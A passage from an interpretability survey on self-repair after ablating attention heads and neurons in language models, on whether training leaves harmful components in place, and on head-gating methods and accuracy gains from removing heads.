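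The direct score was larger than the ablation effect for most prompts and layers. The researchers had expected the opposite, since ablation removes a layer's own contribution and may also disrupt the layers after it. The two measures also correlated poorly in all but the late layers.

To find out why, they ablated one layer at a time and recomputed the direct effect of every other layer. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 raised the most likely token's logit much more than before, while the other later attention layers hardly changed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

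The late MLP layers changed in a different way. Several of them had been lowering the most likely token's logit, and they lowered it by less once the ablation removed the attention layer's large positive contribution, which is how a counterweight should respond.

These were individual examples, so McGrath and colleagues repeated the procedure for every layer and prompt. They summed the changes in direct effect across all later layers and compared the total with the direct effect of the ablated layer. The relation was closest for attention layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance. For all attention layers after the 13th, changes in later layers made up for only part of the loss. In the middle layers, they restored about 70% of it, so ablating a layer with a direct effect of 1 logit would typically lower the most likely token's logit by about 0.3.

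Later attention layers supplied much more of the compensation after ablations in early layers than after ablations in deeper layers. By layer 23, almost all of it came from MLP layers that now suppressed the token less. The most predictable self-repair in the study was therefore mainly weaker suppression, with little new support for the token.

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show why ablation alone can't separate these cases. A component produces $x$, which normally equals some input $u$, and the output is $y = x + f$, where $f$ is the response of a later component. Two choices of $f$ make the output immune to removing $x$:

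| Later component | Response with $x$ intact | Response with $x$ removed | Output in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eraser | $-u$ | $0$ | $0$ |
| Backup | $0$ | $u$ | $u$ |

The first component has a direct effect of $u$ and a total effect of zero in both rows. An eraser keeps the first component's contribution from reaching the output, while a backup lets it through and supplies the same contribution only when the first component fails.

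Wang and colleagues had suspected that models learn self-repair because of dropout, but the study ruled this out by finding self-repair in this model, which DeepMind trained without dropout. The experiments tracked the score of a single token, not the loss, so they don't show whether the MLP layers' opposition improves predictions. McGrath and colleagues list recalibration only as a possibility for later work.

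### Suppressing less and helping more

GPT-2 small provides a closer view, because researchers already know what many of its heads do on the Mary-and-John sentences. McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers and measured how much each later component contributed to the logit difference before and after. If component $c$ contributed $x_c$ before and $y_c$ after, its share of the self-repair is

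$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_{i}(y_i - x_i)}$$

where the sum covers all components after the name movers. The shares of the negative heads 10.7 and 11.10 add up to 39%. The denominator is a net change, so components whose contributions fell make it smaller. The negative heads' share of all the increases would therefore be somewhat less than 39% if any components moved the other way.

Much of the rest came from backup heads, which contribute little while the name movers are working and copy the right name when they are not. The two groups respond to the name movers in opposite ways. The contributions in this table are invented:

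| | Negative head | Backup head |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the name movers on its attention to "Mary" | More attention | Less attention |
| Effect of its attention on the logit of "Mary" | Lowers it | Raises it |
| Contribution with the name movers intact | −2.0 | +0.1 |
| Contribution with the name movers ablated | −0.8 | +0.9 |
| Change | +1.2 | +0.8 |

Both changes count as self-repair, and the formula treats them alike. But after the ablation, the negative head still contributes negatively to the right answer, just less strongly, while the backup head now contributes positively to an answer it had barely affected before.

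Backup heads and negative heads also seem to respond to different information. McDougall and colleagues took the change that ablation causes in the name movers' output and passed only parts of it to the later heads' queries. Leaving out the part along the output direction of "Mary" made little difference to most backup heads, but the negative heads partly depend on that part.

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models' retrieval heads, which find the right name in the sentence and copy it. They removed these heads' output from the inputs of selected later heads but left it in place for the rest of the network. The copy-suppressing heads then opposed the answer less, but the backup heads contributed no more than usual. The suppressors apparently react to the retrieval heads directly, while the backups need some wider change in the network.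 However, McDougall and colleagues examined the weights of GPT-2 small and found that the name movers' output directly reduces backup heads' attention to names, so the mechanism may differ between the two model families.

To explain why a model has backup heads when nobody ablates it during training, Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads can do the same job, and that the earliest one to do it also leaves a signal that the job is complete. Ablating that head would remove the signal, so a later head would do the job instead. As evidence, they report that backup heads sometimes copy names in ordinary text without any ablation, and that these heads also start copying names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. When Rushing and Nanda added the output of one GPT-2 Medium head, 21.1, back into its own input, the head contributed less.

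They present this as speculation and also give evidence against it. In their informal observations, induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token don't seem to have backups.

Ablating heads one at a time can miss backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked 141 heads in GPT-2 small, including eight known backup heads, by the effect of ablating each one alone. A randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head about 60% of the time, barely better than chance. When the ranking instead used how much each head's effect grew after the name movers were removed, the figure rose to 94%. A head with almost no effect in the intact model can therefore have a substantial effect once other heads are removed.

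### Single heads on ordinary text

The Hydra study ablated entire layers on factual prompts, and the experiments on name movers used a single kind of sentence. Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads on general text, in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. For most models they used a million tokens. Since a head has a large direct effect on only a few tokens, they often analyzed only the 2% of tokens where that effect was largest.

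Many heads in the later layers showed incomplete self-repair on average, and the amount varied widely between tokens. On some tokens, self-repair exceeded the head's original direct effect, so removing a head that directly supported the correct token raised that token's logit. Such a head has a positive contribution by DLA but a negative one by ablation.

Part of the self-repair comes from the final normalisation and doesn't require later components to change. If removing a head shrinks the final scale, the rescaling enlarges the other components' contributions. For example, suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit of 10. If removing the head makes the scale 2% smaller, the remaining 9.5 grows to about 9.69. The logit then falls by about 0.31 instead of 0.5, so the self-repair is about 0.19.

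Rushing and Nanda checked how often the scale shrinks when head 11.2 in Pythia-160M is ablated, using the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The scale shrank on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. This head is in the last layer, where the attention heads and the MLP read the same input, so no later component could have compensated for it.

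Across many layers and models, they estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. The figure is rough, partly because some tokens gave extreme percentages and they capped each token's value between 0 and 100% before averaging. They note that the same average could arise if normalisation outweighed the direct effect on 30% of tokens and did little on the others. The 30% is a percentage of the direct effect, although elsewhere they describe it as a share of the self-repair. If only half of a head's direct effect were repaired, normalisation would account for about 60% of the repair.

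Some of the remaining self-repair comes from individual neurons. In Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda ablated head 10.11, which comes just before the last MLP layer. They examined the tokens where that layer compensated most and, for each one, picked out the neuron whose contribution had risen most. In many cases, the neuron's contribution to the correct token had been negative and became less negative after the ablation, which they call anti-erasure. The MLP layer as a whole usually contributed positively to the correct token, so a score for the layer would have hidden the neuron's negative contribution.

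Choosing the neuron with the biggest rise favours neurons that started low, so we would expect some negative starting values by chance. But it would also favour neurons that ended clearly positive, and many of the chosen neurons stayed below zero. The explanation is therefore plausible for these neurons, though a comparison with randomly varying contributions would make it more convincing.

A few neurons can have a substantial effect. On over 40% of the tokens tested in Llama-7B, the strongest compensating neuron, out of 11,008 in its layer, made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. The neurons responsible vary from text to text, and in Pythia-160M no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens. About 40% of neurons also changed by small amounts that largely cancelled out. In Llama-7B, only the strongest compensating neuron typically opposed the correct token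 before the ablation, so anti-erasure may account for less of the repair there.

### How much of the repair is weaker opposition?

Gupta and colleagues separated the sources of self-repair more completely on the Mary-and-John task. They ablated retrieval heads and divided the response of the network into three parts. If $D$ is the direct support that the ablation removes, the fall in the logit difference is

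$$H = D - R - B - N$$

where $R$ is the reduction in copy suppression, $B$ the net change in all other heads and MLP layers, and $N$ the effect of normalisation.

In GPT-2 XL, the copy-suppressing heads normally subtract 0.41 from the logit difference, about 9% of its total. Ablating the ten strongest retrieval heads reduced this opposition by 0.32. Self-repair totalled 0.97, made up of this 0.32, 0.51 from other components and 0.14 from normalisation. Weaker opposition therefore supplied about a third of the repair. This is close to the 39% that the two negative heads supplied in GPT-2 small, although the two percentages have different denominators.

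The proportions vary more among Pythia models. For six sizes, Gupta and colleagues adjusted the ablation to remove about 0.8 logits of direct support, with these average results on 2,000 prompts:

| Model | Direct support removed | Restored by weaker suppression | Restored by other components | Restored by normalisation | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
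| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

In the three smaller models, the retrieval heads directly contributed about 0.8 logits in favor of the right name, but removing them slightly increased that name's lead. The remaining components more than made up for the loss, so the retrieval heads are net-negative as a group when measured by ablation.

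In the 410M model, most of the repair came from weaker suppression. Gupta and colleagues confirmed this by holding later heads at their normal outputs so those heads couldn't react to the ablation. Holding only the backup heads turned the small rise in the logit difference into a fall of 0.08. Holding the copy-suppressing heads as well increased the fall to 0.73, nearly as much as the direct support the ablation had removed.

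They emphasise that larger models recover less. The table supports this for total recovery, but the contribution from weaker suppression doesn't fall steadily with size, since it was zero at 1B and 1.4B. They chose the two heads in each model whose weights looked most like copy suppression, and at 1B and 1.4B those heads may do little suppressing on this task.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models depend on suppression because their middle layers overshoot. In the four smaller models, the right name's lead over the wrong one, measured after each layer, rises above its final value and then falls. In the two largest, the lead is highest after the last layer. The overshoot disappears when they compare the right name with the average of the rest of the vocabulary instead of with the wrong name, so the explanation depends on which comparison matters for the model.

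### Heads that erase

Clean-up produces the same pattern as a counterweight, with a negative score that tracks another component's positive score. But the vector that a clean-up component removes may have nothing to do with the answer. The clearest known example of clean-up is in gelu-4l, a small four-layer transformer, where head 0.2 writes a vector and heads in layer 2 remove it.

To follow the vector through the model, take the output $b$ of head 0.2 and some other vector $a$, such as the residual stream or another head's output. The projection ratio is

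$$\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}$$

The projection ratio is 1 if $a$ contains exactly what the head wrote, 0 if $a$ contains nothing along that direction, and −1 if $a$ cancels what the head wrote. Across 300 texts from the training data, the ratio for the residual stream was close to 1 after head 0.2 and stayed there through layer 1. It fell to about 0 after the attention heads in layer 2. Six of those heads, 2.2 to 2.7, wrote against the direction. Their combined projection ratio had a median of −0.903, which means they removed about 90% of what head 0.2 had written.

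The six heads remove the vector because they read it. Subtracting the output of head 0.2 only from the values that the layer 2 heads copy prevents most of the erasure.

Head 0.2 seems to carry information about position in the text, which earlier layers may need but the output does not. Its vector still has some projection onto the output direction of every token, so DLA gives it a score. On the prompt "I went to university at Michigan", for example, the score shows noticeable support for "State". Giving the head unrelated text of the same length leaves this score almost unchanged, so the support can't come from recognising the name of a university.

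Suppose the writer head scores +2.0 on a prompt like this and the erasers together score −1.8, leaving 0.2 in the output. If the correct token happened to lie in the opposite direction, the writer would score −2.0 and the erasers +1.8, although all seven heads would be doing the same thing. It would therefore be a mistake to call the erasers harmful on one prompt and helpful on the other, or to credit the writer with an answer that it played no direct part in.

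This cancellation also appears across about 30,000 positions in ordinary text. At each position, a component's score measured how much it supported the model's most likely token over the second most likely. The six erasers' combined score had a correlation of only −0.159 with the writer's score, but the erasers also read from other components. For the part of their output that came from reading the writer, head 0.2, the correlation was −0.716.

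A counterweight and an eraser therefore look alike if we only ablate the earlier component, because both then write less against it. They differ in what they respond to. Head 10.7 lowers the score of a token the model is about to predict, so the sign of its contribution is consistently related to the prediction. The erasers in gelu-4l remove a vector whose relation to the prediction is largely accidental. The late MLP layers in the Hydra study could be doing either, or both. The evidence for clean-up comes from only one head in a very small model, and nobody has established what later layers do with the cleared space.

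### When the sign itself changes

An ablation compares two states of the network, one with the earlier component and one without it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, changed the earlier component gradually instead. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, using pairs that differed in a single detail. In each model, they found one or two neurons that accounted for slightly more than half of the preference for the right verdict, and called these neurons the core.

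They then set the core to different values, which they describe with a dose $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the core has its normal value. At 0 it is halfway between its values for the true and the false statement, so it no longer distinguishes them, and at −1 it has the value that belongs to the opposite statement. Within this range, the contribution $E$ of a later component to the right verdict followed roughly a straight line:

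$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here "own" is the contribution that remains when the core is neutral, and $\gamma$ is the component's response to the core. If $\gamma$ is negative, the component's contribution rises as the core's support for the right verdict falls. Ahmad and colleagues report the fitted lines for one neuron from each model, which give these contributions on true statements:

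| Model | Neuron | Core normal | Core neutral | Core reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 23.8972 | −0.04 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38.7088 | −1.06 | −0.33 | +0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.13033 | −2.94 | −1.78 | −0.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.8773 | −0.80 | −0.40 | −0.01 |

Making the core neutral weakened all four neurons' opposition to the right verdict but did not eliminate it, so part of each neuron's opposition is unrelated to the core. Reversing the core made the neurons in Llama and Gemma support the right verdict. Their weights had not changed, and they still pushed against the core, which now favoured the wrong verdict.

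The sign of a component's net contribution therefore depends on the state of the network. The Gemma neuron is net-negative when the core works normally, but it would be net-positive in a model whose core often favoured the wrong verdict.

Ahmad and colleagues also tested GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Seven of the ten later heads they tested responded linearly, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.886, followed by backup head 11.2 at −0.127. They conclude that self-repair in general is the release of opposition already present in the intact model.

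That conclusion suits head 10.7 better than the backup heads. A negative slope means that a head contributes more as the name movers contribute less, whether it goes from −2.0 to −0.8 or from +0.1 to +0.9. The straight line is evidence that backup heads don't switch on only after serious damage, since they respond to small changes too. But it doesn't show that they opposed the right name beforehand. Ahmad and colleagues call both kinds of head counterweights, using the word more broadly than most of this literature does.

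The line is an approximation. On the true-or-false task, it predicted contributions at doses left out of the fit with a typical error of 9% of each component's range, but a slightly curved line predicted them better. Of the 81 later components examined on that task, 52 had reliably negative slopes and 16 had reliably positive slopes. The researchers had chosen these components because their weights were linked to words for truth or falsehood, so the proportions may differ elsewhere in the models.

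Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked after swapping a neuron's value for another that it normally takes. Rushing and Nanda, who removed heads, estimate 30%. The different interventions may explain the gap, because removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream and swapping a neuron's value doesn't necessarily.

In GPT-2 small, the one clear exception to the straight line was the other negative head, 11.10, whose contribution fell and then rose as the dose changed. Ahmad and colleagues traced the curve to head 10.7, which was also reacting to the name movers. When they controlled 10.7 together with the name movers, the response of 11.10 became nearly straight and almost four times as steep.

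## Would training leave a harmful component in place?

A component that works against the right answer in one state of the network may support it in another, so a negative score alone does not show that the component is faulty. Calling it faulty requires a standard, and the usual standards can give different answers for the same head.

### Loss, accuracy and what the designers wanted

Researchers can judge a component by the model's loss on text like its training data, by accuracy on a task, or by how well the model does what its designers wanted. The hedging head in the earlier calibration example always subtracts 3.8 from the favoured token's logit, which lowers the correct answer's logit by 3.42 on average. But the head also reduces the loss, and it doesn't change accuracy. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small is a real example of a similar conflict. It lowers the right name's logit in the Mary-and-John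 sentences but reduces the loss on web text.

Low loss can also conflict with what the designers wanted. Many people write "could of" when they mean "could have". A head that raises the score of "of" after "could" in carelessly written text helps the model predict that text, so training will tend to strengthen the head, even though a company building a writing assistant would call it a fault.

Philosophers distinguish why a part is there from what it now does. Larry Wright, in *Functions* (1973), argued that a part's function is the effect that explains why the part is there. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Robert Cummins, in *Functional Analysis* (1975), defined a part's function as what it contributes to a capacity of the larger system, whatever the part's history. Ablating a head in a finished model gives evidence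 about its function in Cummins's sense. Identifying its function in Wright's sense requires evidence from training, such as versions of the model saved along the way. The two functions can differ if a head forms because it improves predictions on web text, but the model's users care only about arithmetic.

### The training argument

Training adjusts weights to lower the loss, which is a reason to doubt that a trained model contains heads that only do harm. This argument is derived from calculus rather than from experiments.

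Multiply a head's output by a number $g$ at every position in every text. At $g = 1$ the head works normally, and at $g = 0$ it writes nothing. The head's last step is to multiply by its output weights $W$, so scaling its output by $g$ has the same effect as replacing $W$ with $gW$. By the chain rule, the average training loss $\mathcal{L}$ changes with $g$ at the rate

$$\left.\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dg}\right|_{g=1} = \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}}$$

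This is the inner product of the output weights with their gradient. At a stationary point of the loss, every derivative on the right is zero, so the sum is zero.

Weight decay changes the result slightly. If training minimises $\mathcal{L} + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$, a stationary point has $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial W_{ij} = -2\lambda W_{ij}$, and therefore

$$\left.\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dg}\right|_{g=1} = -2\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$$

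The derivative of the training loss with respect to the head's output scale is negative unless the output weights are all zero. Turning the head down slightly would therefore raise the training loss, so the head is useful at the margin.

Both the loss and this rate are averages over the training text. If turning a head up raises the loss on some inputs, it must therefore lower the loss on others by at least as much in total. For example, if it raises the loss at a rate of 0.09 nats per unit of $g$ on 10% of tokens, it must lower the loss at an average rate of at least 0.01 on the other 90%.

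However, the compensating benefit can be tiny. If one token in a million belongs to a certain type of sentence, a head that raises the loss on those tokens at a rate of 1 nat only has to lower it on the rest at a rate of about a millionth of a nat. Training weights inputs by how common they are, so it offers little protection against a head that does serious harm on rare inputs, even if the designers care a lot about them.

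### Related arguments in pruning research

Researchers have used similar reasoning in pruning, which makes a network smaller by removing parts that matter little. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) studied image networks, in which each feature map is a grid of activations that responds to one kind of pattern. They estimated the effect of removing a feature map by multiplying its activation by the derivative of the loss with respect to that activation, and noted that this product averages zero after enough training.

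An older method, Optimal Brain Damage, therefore ignores the product and uses the curvature of the loss. Molchanov and colleagues kept the product but took its absolute value, because it still varies from example to example. They used the zero average to choose a pruning score, not to argue that every feature map is useful.

*Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) applied the same idea to attention heads. It gave each head a mask variable that plays the role of $g$, and scored the head by the average absolute derivative of the loss with respect to that variable. The paper found the absolute value crucial, because large positive and negative values on different examples would otherwise cancel. The derivation shows that, near a stationary point, the signed average on training text is close to zero for every head, including the most important ones, so it can't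 distinguish a useful head from a harmful one.

### From a small change to complete removal

The derivative describes a small change in $g$, but an ablation takes $g$ from 1 to 0. In a hypothetical case, the loss might be 3.00 at full strength, 3.06 at half strength and 2.98 with the head removed, perhaps because a backup head takes over properly only when the original signal disappears. Training could then leave the head at full strength, even though the loss would be lower without it.

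Molchanov and colleagues found signs of this gap between small changes and complete removal. They took VGG-16, an image classifier fine-tuned to recognise 200 bird species, and measured how the loss changed when they removed each of its 4,224 feature maps. Their measurements indicated that removing some of the maps individually would lower the loss. But when they pruned many maps in sequence, accuracy stayed higher if they started with the maps whose removal changed the loss least in either direction, rather than those whose removal lowered it most. They attribute this to instability that builds up from large changes.

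There is one setting in which complete removal can't help. If a component adds to the logits directly, with no later component reading its output and no final normalisation, the logits change linearly with $g$. The loss is a convex function of the logits, so its graph against $g$ never dips below a tangent line. At a stationary point with weight decay, this gives

$$\mathcal{L}(0) \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}(1) - \mathcal{L}'(1) \;=\; \mathcal{L}(1) + 2\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$$

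Removing the component must therefore raise the training loss. Neurons in the last MLP layer of Baroni and colleagues' versions of GPT-2 without LayerNorm meet the structural conditions, but attention heads in ordinary GPT-2 do not, because even those in the last layer feed into an MLP layer and the final normalisation.

Stationarity also has a simple meaning in this setting. Let $\delta_j$ be the amount the component adds to the logit of token $j$, $p_j$ the complete model's probability for that token, and $y$ the actual next token. Without weight decay, a zero derivative requires

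$$\mathbb{E}[\delta_y] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j p_j\,\delta_j\Big]$$

On average, the component must change the actual next token's logit by as much as it would if that token were drawn from the model's own predictions. The hedging head meets this condition because it subtracts 3.8 from the logit of a token that is correct 90% of the time and to which the model gives a probability of 90%, so both averages are −3.42. Here the loss is lowest at $g = 1$, even though the head's average contribution to the correct answer is well below zero.

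### Whether training reaches a stationary point

Large networks may never reach the state that the derivation assumes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, trained the image classifier ResNet101 on the ImageNet dataset and the language model Transformer-XL on text from Wikipedia. In both, the training loss levelled off while the gradient stayed well above zero. Lower learning rates on ImageNet produced larger gradients, and extending one run to 300 passes through the data didn't bring the gradient down. The gradient could reach zero on CIFAR-10, a much smaller image dataset. They suggest that in the large-scale runs the weights keep moving while the loss, averaged over time, settles.

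*Taxonomy of Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning* (2019) likewise reports that zero gradients are rare in convolutional image networks. For some of these networks, the best pruning score included the gradient term that other methods drop.

The derivation doesn't need every gradient to vanish, though. It concerns only one direction for each head, the overall size of its output weights. Under plain gradient descent without weight decay, with step size $\eta$ and gradient $G_t$ at step $t$, that size changes by

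$$\lVert W_{t+1}\rVert^2 - \lVert W_t\rVert^2 = -2\eta\,\langle W_t, G_t\rangle + \eta^2\lVert G_t\rVert^2$$

If the size of the weights has stopped drifting, the right-hand side averages zero over many steps. The average of $\langle W, G\rangle$, the rate in the derivation, then equals $\tfrac{\eta}{2}$ times the average of $\lVert G\rVert^2$, which is small and positive. The constant movement of the weights keeps them slightly larger than would be best for the loss alone, so a head could be mildly harmful at the margin. Weight decay has the opposite effect. Most language models train with Adam, which rescales gradients, so the equation is only a guide to them.

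The version with weight decay has a further problem. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) proves that a loss with weight decay has no stationary point if the network has non-zero weights whose overall scale doesn't affect its output. Shrinking those weights would always reduce the penalty without changing the output.

Pythia models have a set of weights like this. Doubling the embeddings and every component's output weights and biases would double the residual stream, and normalisation would undo the doubling almost exactly. Because scaling up all these parts together barely changes the loss, scaling up each one slightly on its own can't lower the loss in every case. The result for an individual head is best read as a tendency.

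### When two tasks conflict

Even at an exact stationary point, the gradient is zero only for the loss that training last minimised. Fine-tuning introduces a new objective and may be too short to shrink heads that were useful only for the old one. When the objective covers several tasks, the best overall solution can include a head that harms one of them.

Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, prove this for a small attention model with three heads. The input has three slots, and $U$, $V$ and $W$ are independent random values of +1 or −1:

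- On task A, the input is $(U, V, 0)$ and the right answer is $bV$.
- On task B, the input is $(U, 0, W)$ and the right answer is $aU + cW$.

The model should ignore $U$ on task A but give it the coefficient $a$ on task B. It can't do both, because it processes each slot separately and so can't use the zeros to recognise the task. If it gives $U$ the coefficient $k$, the squared error from $U$ is $k^2$ on task A and $(a-k)^2$ on task B. The average is lowest at $k = a/2$. For $a = 2$, and supposing that one head carries all of $U$ and nothing else, the errors are:

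| | Error on task A | Error on task B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head that carries $U$ intact ($k = 1$) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Head that carries $U$ removed ($k = 0$) | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Nguyen and colleagues show that gradient descent from small random weights concentrates the conflicting feature in particular heads and reaches the best possible solution for the two tasks combined. Anyone who tested only task A would still conclude that the head was a fault, since removing it eliminates the error. Overfitting can't explain that error, because the model has no measurement noise or small training sample.

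The example works only if the model can't tell the tasks apart. A transformer that reads the whole prompt could learn to use $U$ only on task B, which would remove the conflict. Nguyen and colleagues also found small sets of heads in real language models whose removal raises accuracy, but they don't claim that this mechanism is the cause.

Accuracy gains like these are compatible with the derivation because training minimises loss, not accuracy. The same applies to BLEU, the translation-quality score that Michel and colleagues used. When they removed heads one at a time from one part of a translation model, BLEU changed significantly for only 8 of 96 heads, and it improved for four of those.

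### Causal Head Gating

If harmful heads usually have some compensating use, few heads should do harm under all conditions. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) provide evidence on how many heads consistently interfere with a particular task, which is a narrower question. They multiply each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, which works like $g$, and keep the model's weights frozen. They then adjust all the gates together to maximize the probability of the target text.

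A gate might end up near 1 because the head helps, or just because the head makes no difference. To separate these cases, Nam and colleagues fit the gates without any added pressure and then continue from that point twice. One fit, $G^+$, adds a slight push towards 1, and the other, $G^-$, adds a slight push towards 0. Only a head with little effect on the task should follow the push in both fits:

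| Role | Gate in $G^+$ | Gate in $G^-$ | Expected effect of removing the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | Worse performance |
| Interfering | Low | Low | Better performance |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | Little or no change |

A head's facilitation score is its gate in $G^-$, and its interference score is 1 minus its gate in $G^+$. Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, including one trained to follow instructions. They used three tasks, covering mathematical problems, syntax and common-sense questions, and repeated each fit with ten random seeds.

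To check the labels, they switched heads on and off while leaving the other gates at their $G^+$ values. Removing facilitating heads lowered the probability of the target text, removing irrelevant heads made almost no difference, and removing interfering heads raised it. This supports the labels for the gated model, in which other interfering heads are already turned down, but a head could have a different effect in the intact model.

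The next table gives the percentage of heads that scored at least 0.5 in all ten seeds and the percentage that did so in at least one. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest of the four models.

| Task | Interfering in every seed | Interfering in at least one | Facilitating in every seed | Facilitating in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.0–0.2% | 51.3–59.2% | 0.7–1.5% | 67.9–72.8% |
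| Common sense | 0.0–0.6% | 22.2–55.7% | 3.0–18.7% | 56.6–75.4% |
| Mathematics | 0.1–1.3% | 13.8–47.2% | 18.3–38.3% | 74.4–81.1% |

Across all models and tasks, 0.0% to 1.3% of heads interfere in every seed, but 13.8% to 59.2% interfere in at least one.

### Why so few heads interfere every time

The model's weights are identical in all ten runs, and only the gates differ. Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains several overlapping sets of heads that can each do the task, and that a head's role depends on which other heads are active.

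This could happen if two heads, P and Q, interfered with each other, so that the model scored 3 with either one alone but only 2 with both. A fit with one seed might keep P and turn Q down, while a fit with another seed does the reverse. Each head would then count as interfering in at least one seed but not in all of them, though neither would be faulty on its own. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly suggests that competition between circuits may explain why removing a few heads can slightly improve performance.

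Chance in the fitting could also produce much of the gap. The percentage of heads that interfere in at least one seed can only rise as researchers add seeds. If each run labelled heads at random, independently of the other runs, a rate of 8.6% per run would be enough to label 59.2% of heads at least once in ten runs, and a rate of 1.5% would be enough to label 13.8%. The high figures are therefore weak evidence that a large fraction of heads do harm, even in particular combinations. Counting the seeds in which each head interferes would help, because heads with a real but variable role should interfere in several runs more often than chance predicts.

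Chance can't explain the heads that interfere in all ten runs. If a head had an 8.6% chance of receiving the label in each run, it would receive it in all ten about once in 45 billion cases. The largest share of such heads is 1.3%, on mathematics in Llama-3.2-3B, or about nine of the model's 672 heads. They are reasonable candidates for faults if mathematics is the standard.

Consistently interfering heads may still be useful elsewhere. The percentages don't show whether the same heads interfere on all three tasks, and Nam and colleagues didn't fit gates on general training text, where the derivation predicts a compensating benefit. The small number of these heads therefore fits the derivation but doesn't confirm it. The criterion is also strict, since a head that interferes in nine seeds out of ten doesn't count. On syntax, consistently facilitating heads are rare too, at no more than 1.5%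 of heads, which suggests that some of the scarcity comes from labels that change between seeds. The mathematics results are more informative, because consistently facilitating heads outnumber consistently interfering ones by at least 18 to 1 in every model.

### Judging heads by calibration instead

Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, adapted Causal Head Gating to use a different target, the model's own answers. They sorted a model's answers to multiple-choice questions into four groups, by whether the answer was right and whether its probability was at least 50%, and fitted gates separately for each group. A head that facilitates confident wrong answers helps the model reproduce its mistakes, so here the label "facilitating" indicates a harmful contribution.

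They combined these heads with heads that don't help produce confident correct answers, ranked them all, and typically switched off the top six to eight. They report that this improved calibration on five question sets while maintaining accuracy in models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families.

This is evidence that the chosen heads make calibration worse as a group, but not that each one is a fault, since some may contribute nothing. Ren and colleagues also use "interfering" for heads with a high gate under the push towards 1 and a low gate under the push towards 0, which Nam and colleagues call "irrelevant". The mix-up doesn't affect the selection, because the method treats both roles as non-facilitating. More seriously, the selection doesn't check for a compensating benefit, so a head can qualify for removal by supporting confident mistakes even if it also supports confident right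 answers.

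## What does it show when removing a component raises accuracy?

If removing a component makes a model answer more questions correctly, the component was causing mistakes on those questions. This is stronger evidence of a fault than a negative contribution to the logit difference, which may not change any answers. Several studies report such gains, some of them large, in language and image models.

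A gain in accuracy means less if the researchers chose the component because removing it helped on the same questions they report. The gain also doesn't show whether the component helps the model answer correctly on other inputs.

### Writers and cancellers

The strongest case for treating net-negative components as faults comes from Wang's experiments on three Pythia models. The models had to work out a rule from four labelled examples and use it to label a pair of digits A or B. In the hierarchical task, the rule might be that a pair gets an A if its first digit is above 3, or if its digits add up to more than 7. In the modular task, the label depends on whether the sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7.

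For each combination of model and task, Wang used 192 prompts to find heads whose direct contribution depended on the labels in the prompt, and added the heads with the largest direct contributions. This left 20 to 30 candidates. To give each candidate a role, Wang built 200 pairs of prompts that ended in the same digits but followed different rules. Let $R$ be the log-probability of the original prompt's right label minus that of the other label. A head's score is the average over pairs of

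$$\frac{R_{\text{head restored}} - R_{\text{changed rule}}}{R_{\text{original rule}} - R_{\text{changed rule}}}$$

where "head restored" means that the model runs on the prompt with the changed rule but receives the head's direct contribution from the original prompt. Wang dropped pairs in which the denominator was 0.5 nats or less, which left about half of them.

Heads with a statistically significant score of at least 0.05 counted as "writers", and those at −0.05 or below counted as "cancellers". The six combinations had 54 writer roles and 27 canceller roles in total, with some heads appearing in both tasks. The strongest canceller in the 410M model, head 11.4, scored −0.22 on the hierarchical task, so restoring it moved the model 22% of the full distance in the wrong direction.

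Wang then kept the roles fixed and tested the groups on 500 new prompts per combination. Zero-ablating the cancellers produced the gains of 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points mentioned earlier, and zero-ablating the writers lowered accuracy every time. The changes in $R$ had the same signs on five further sets of 500 prompts. So these gains don't come from choosing heads on the test questions.

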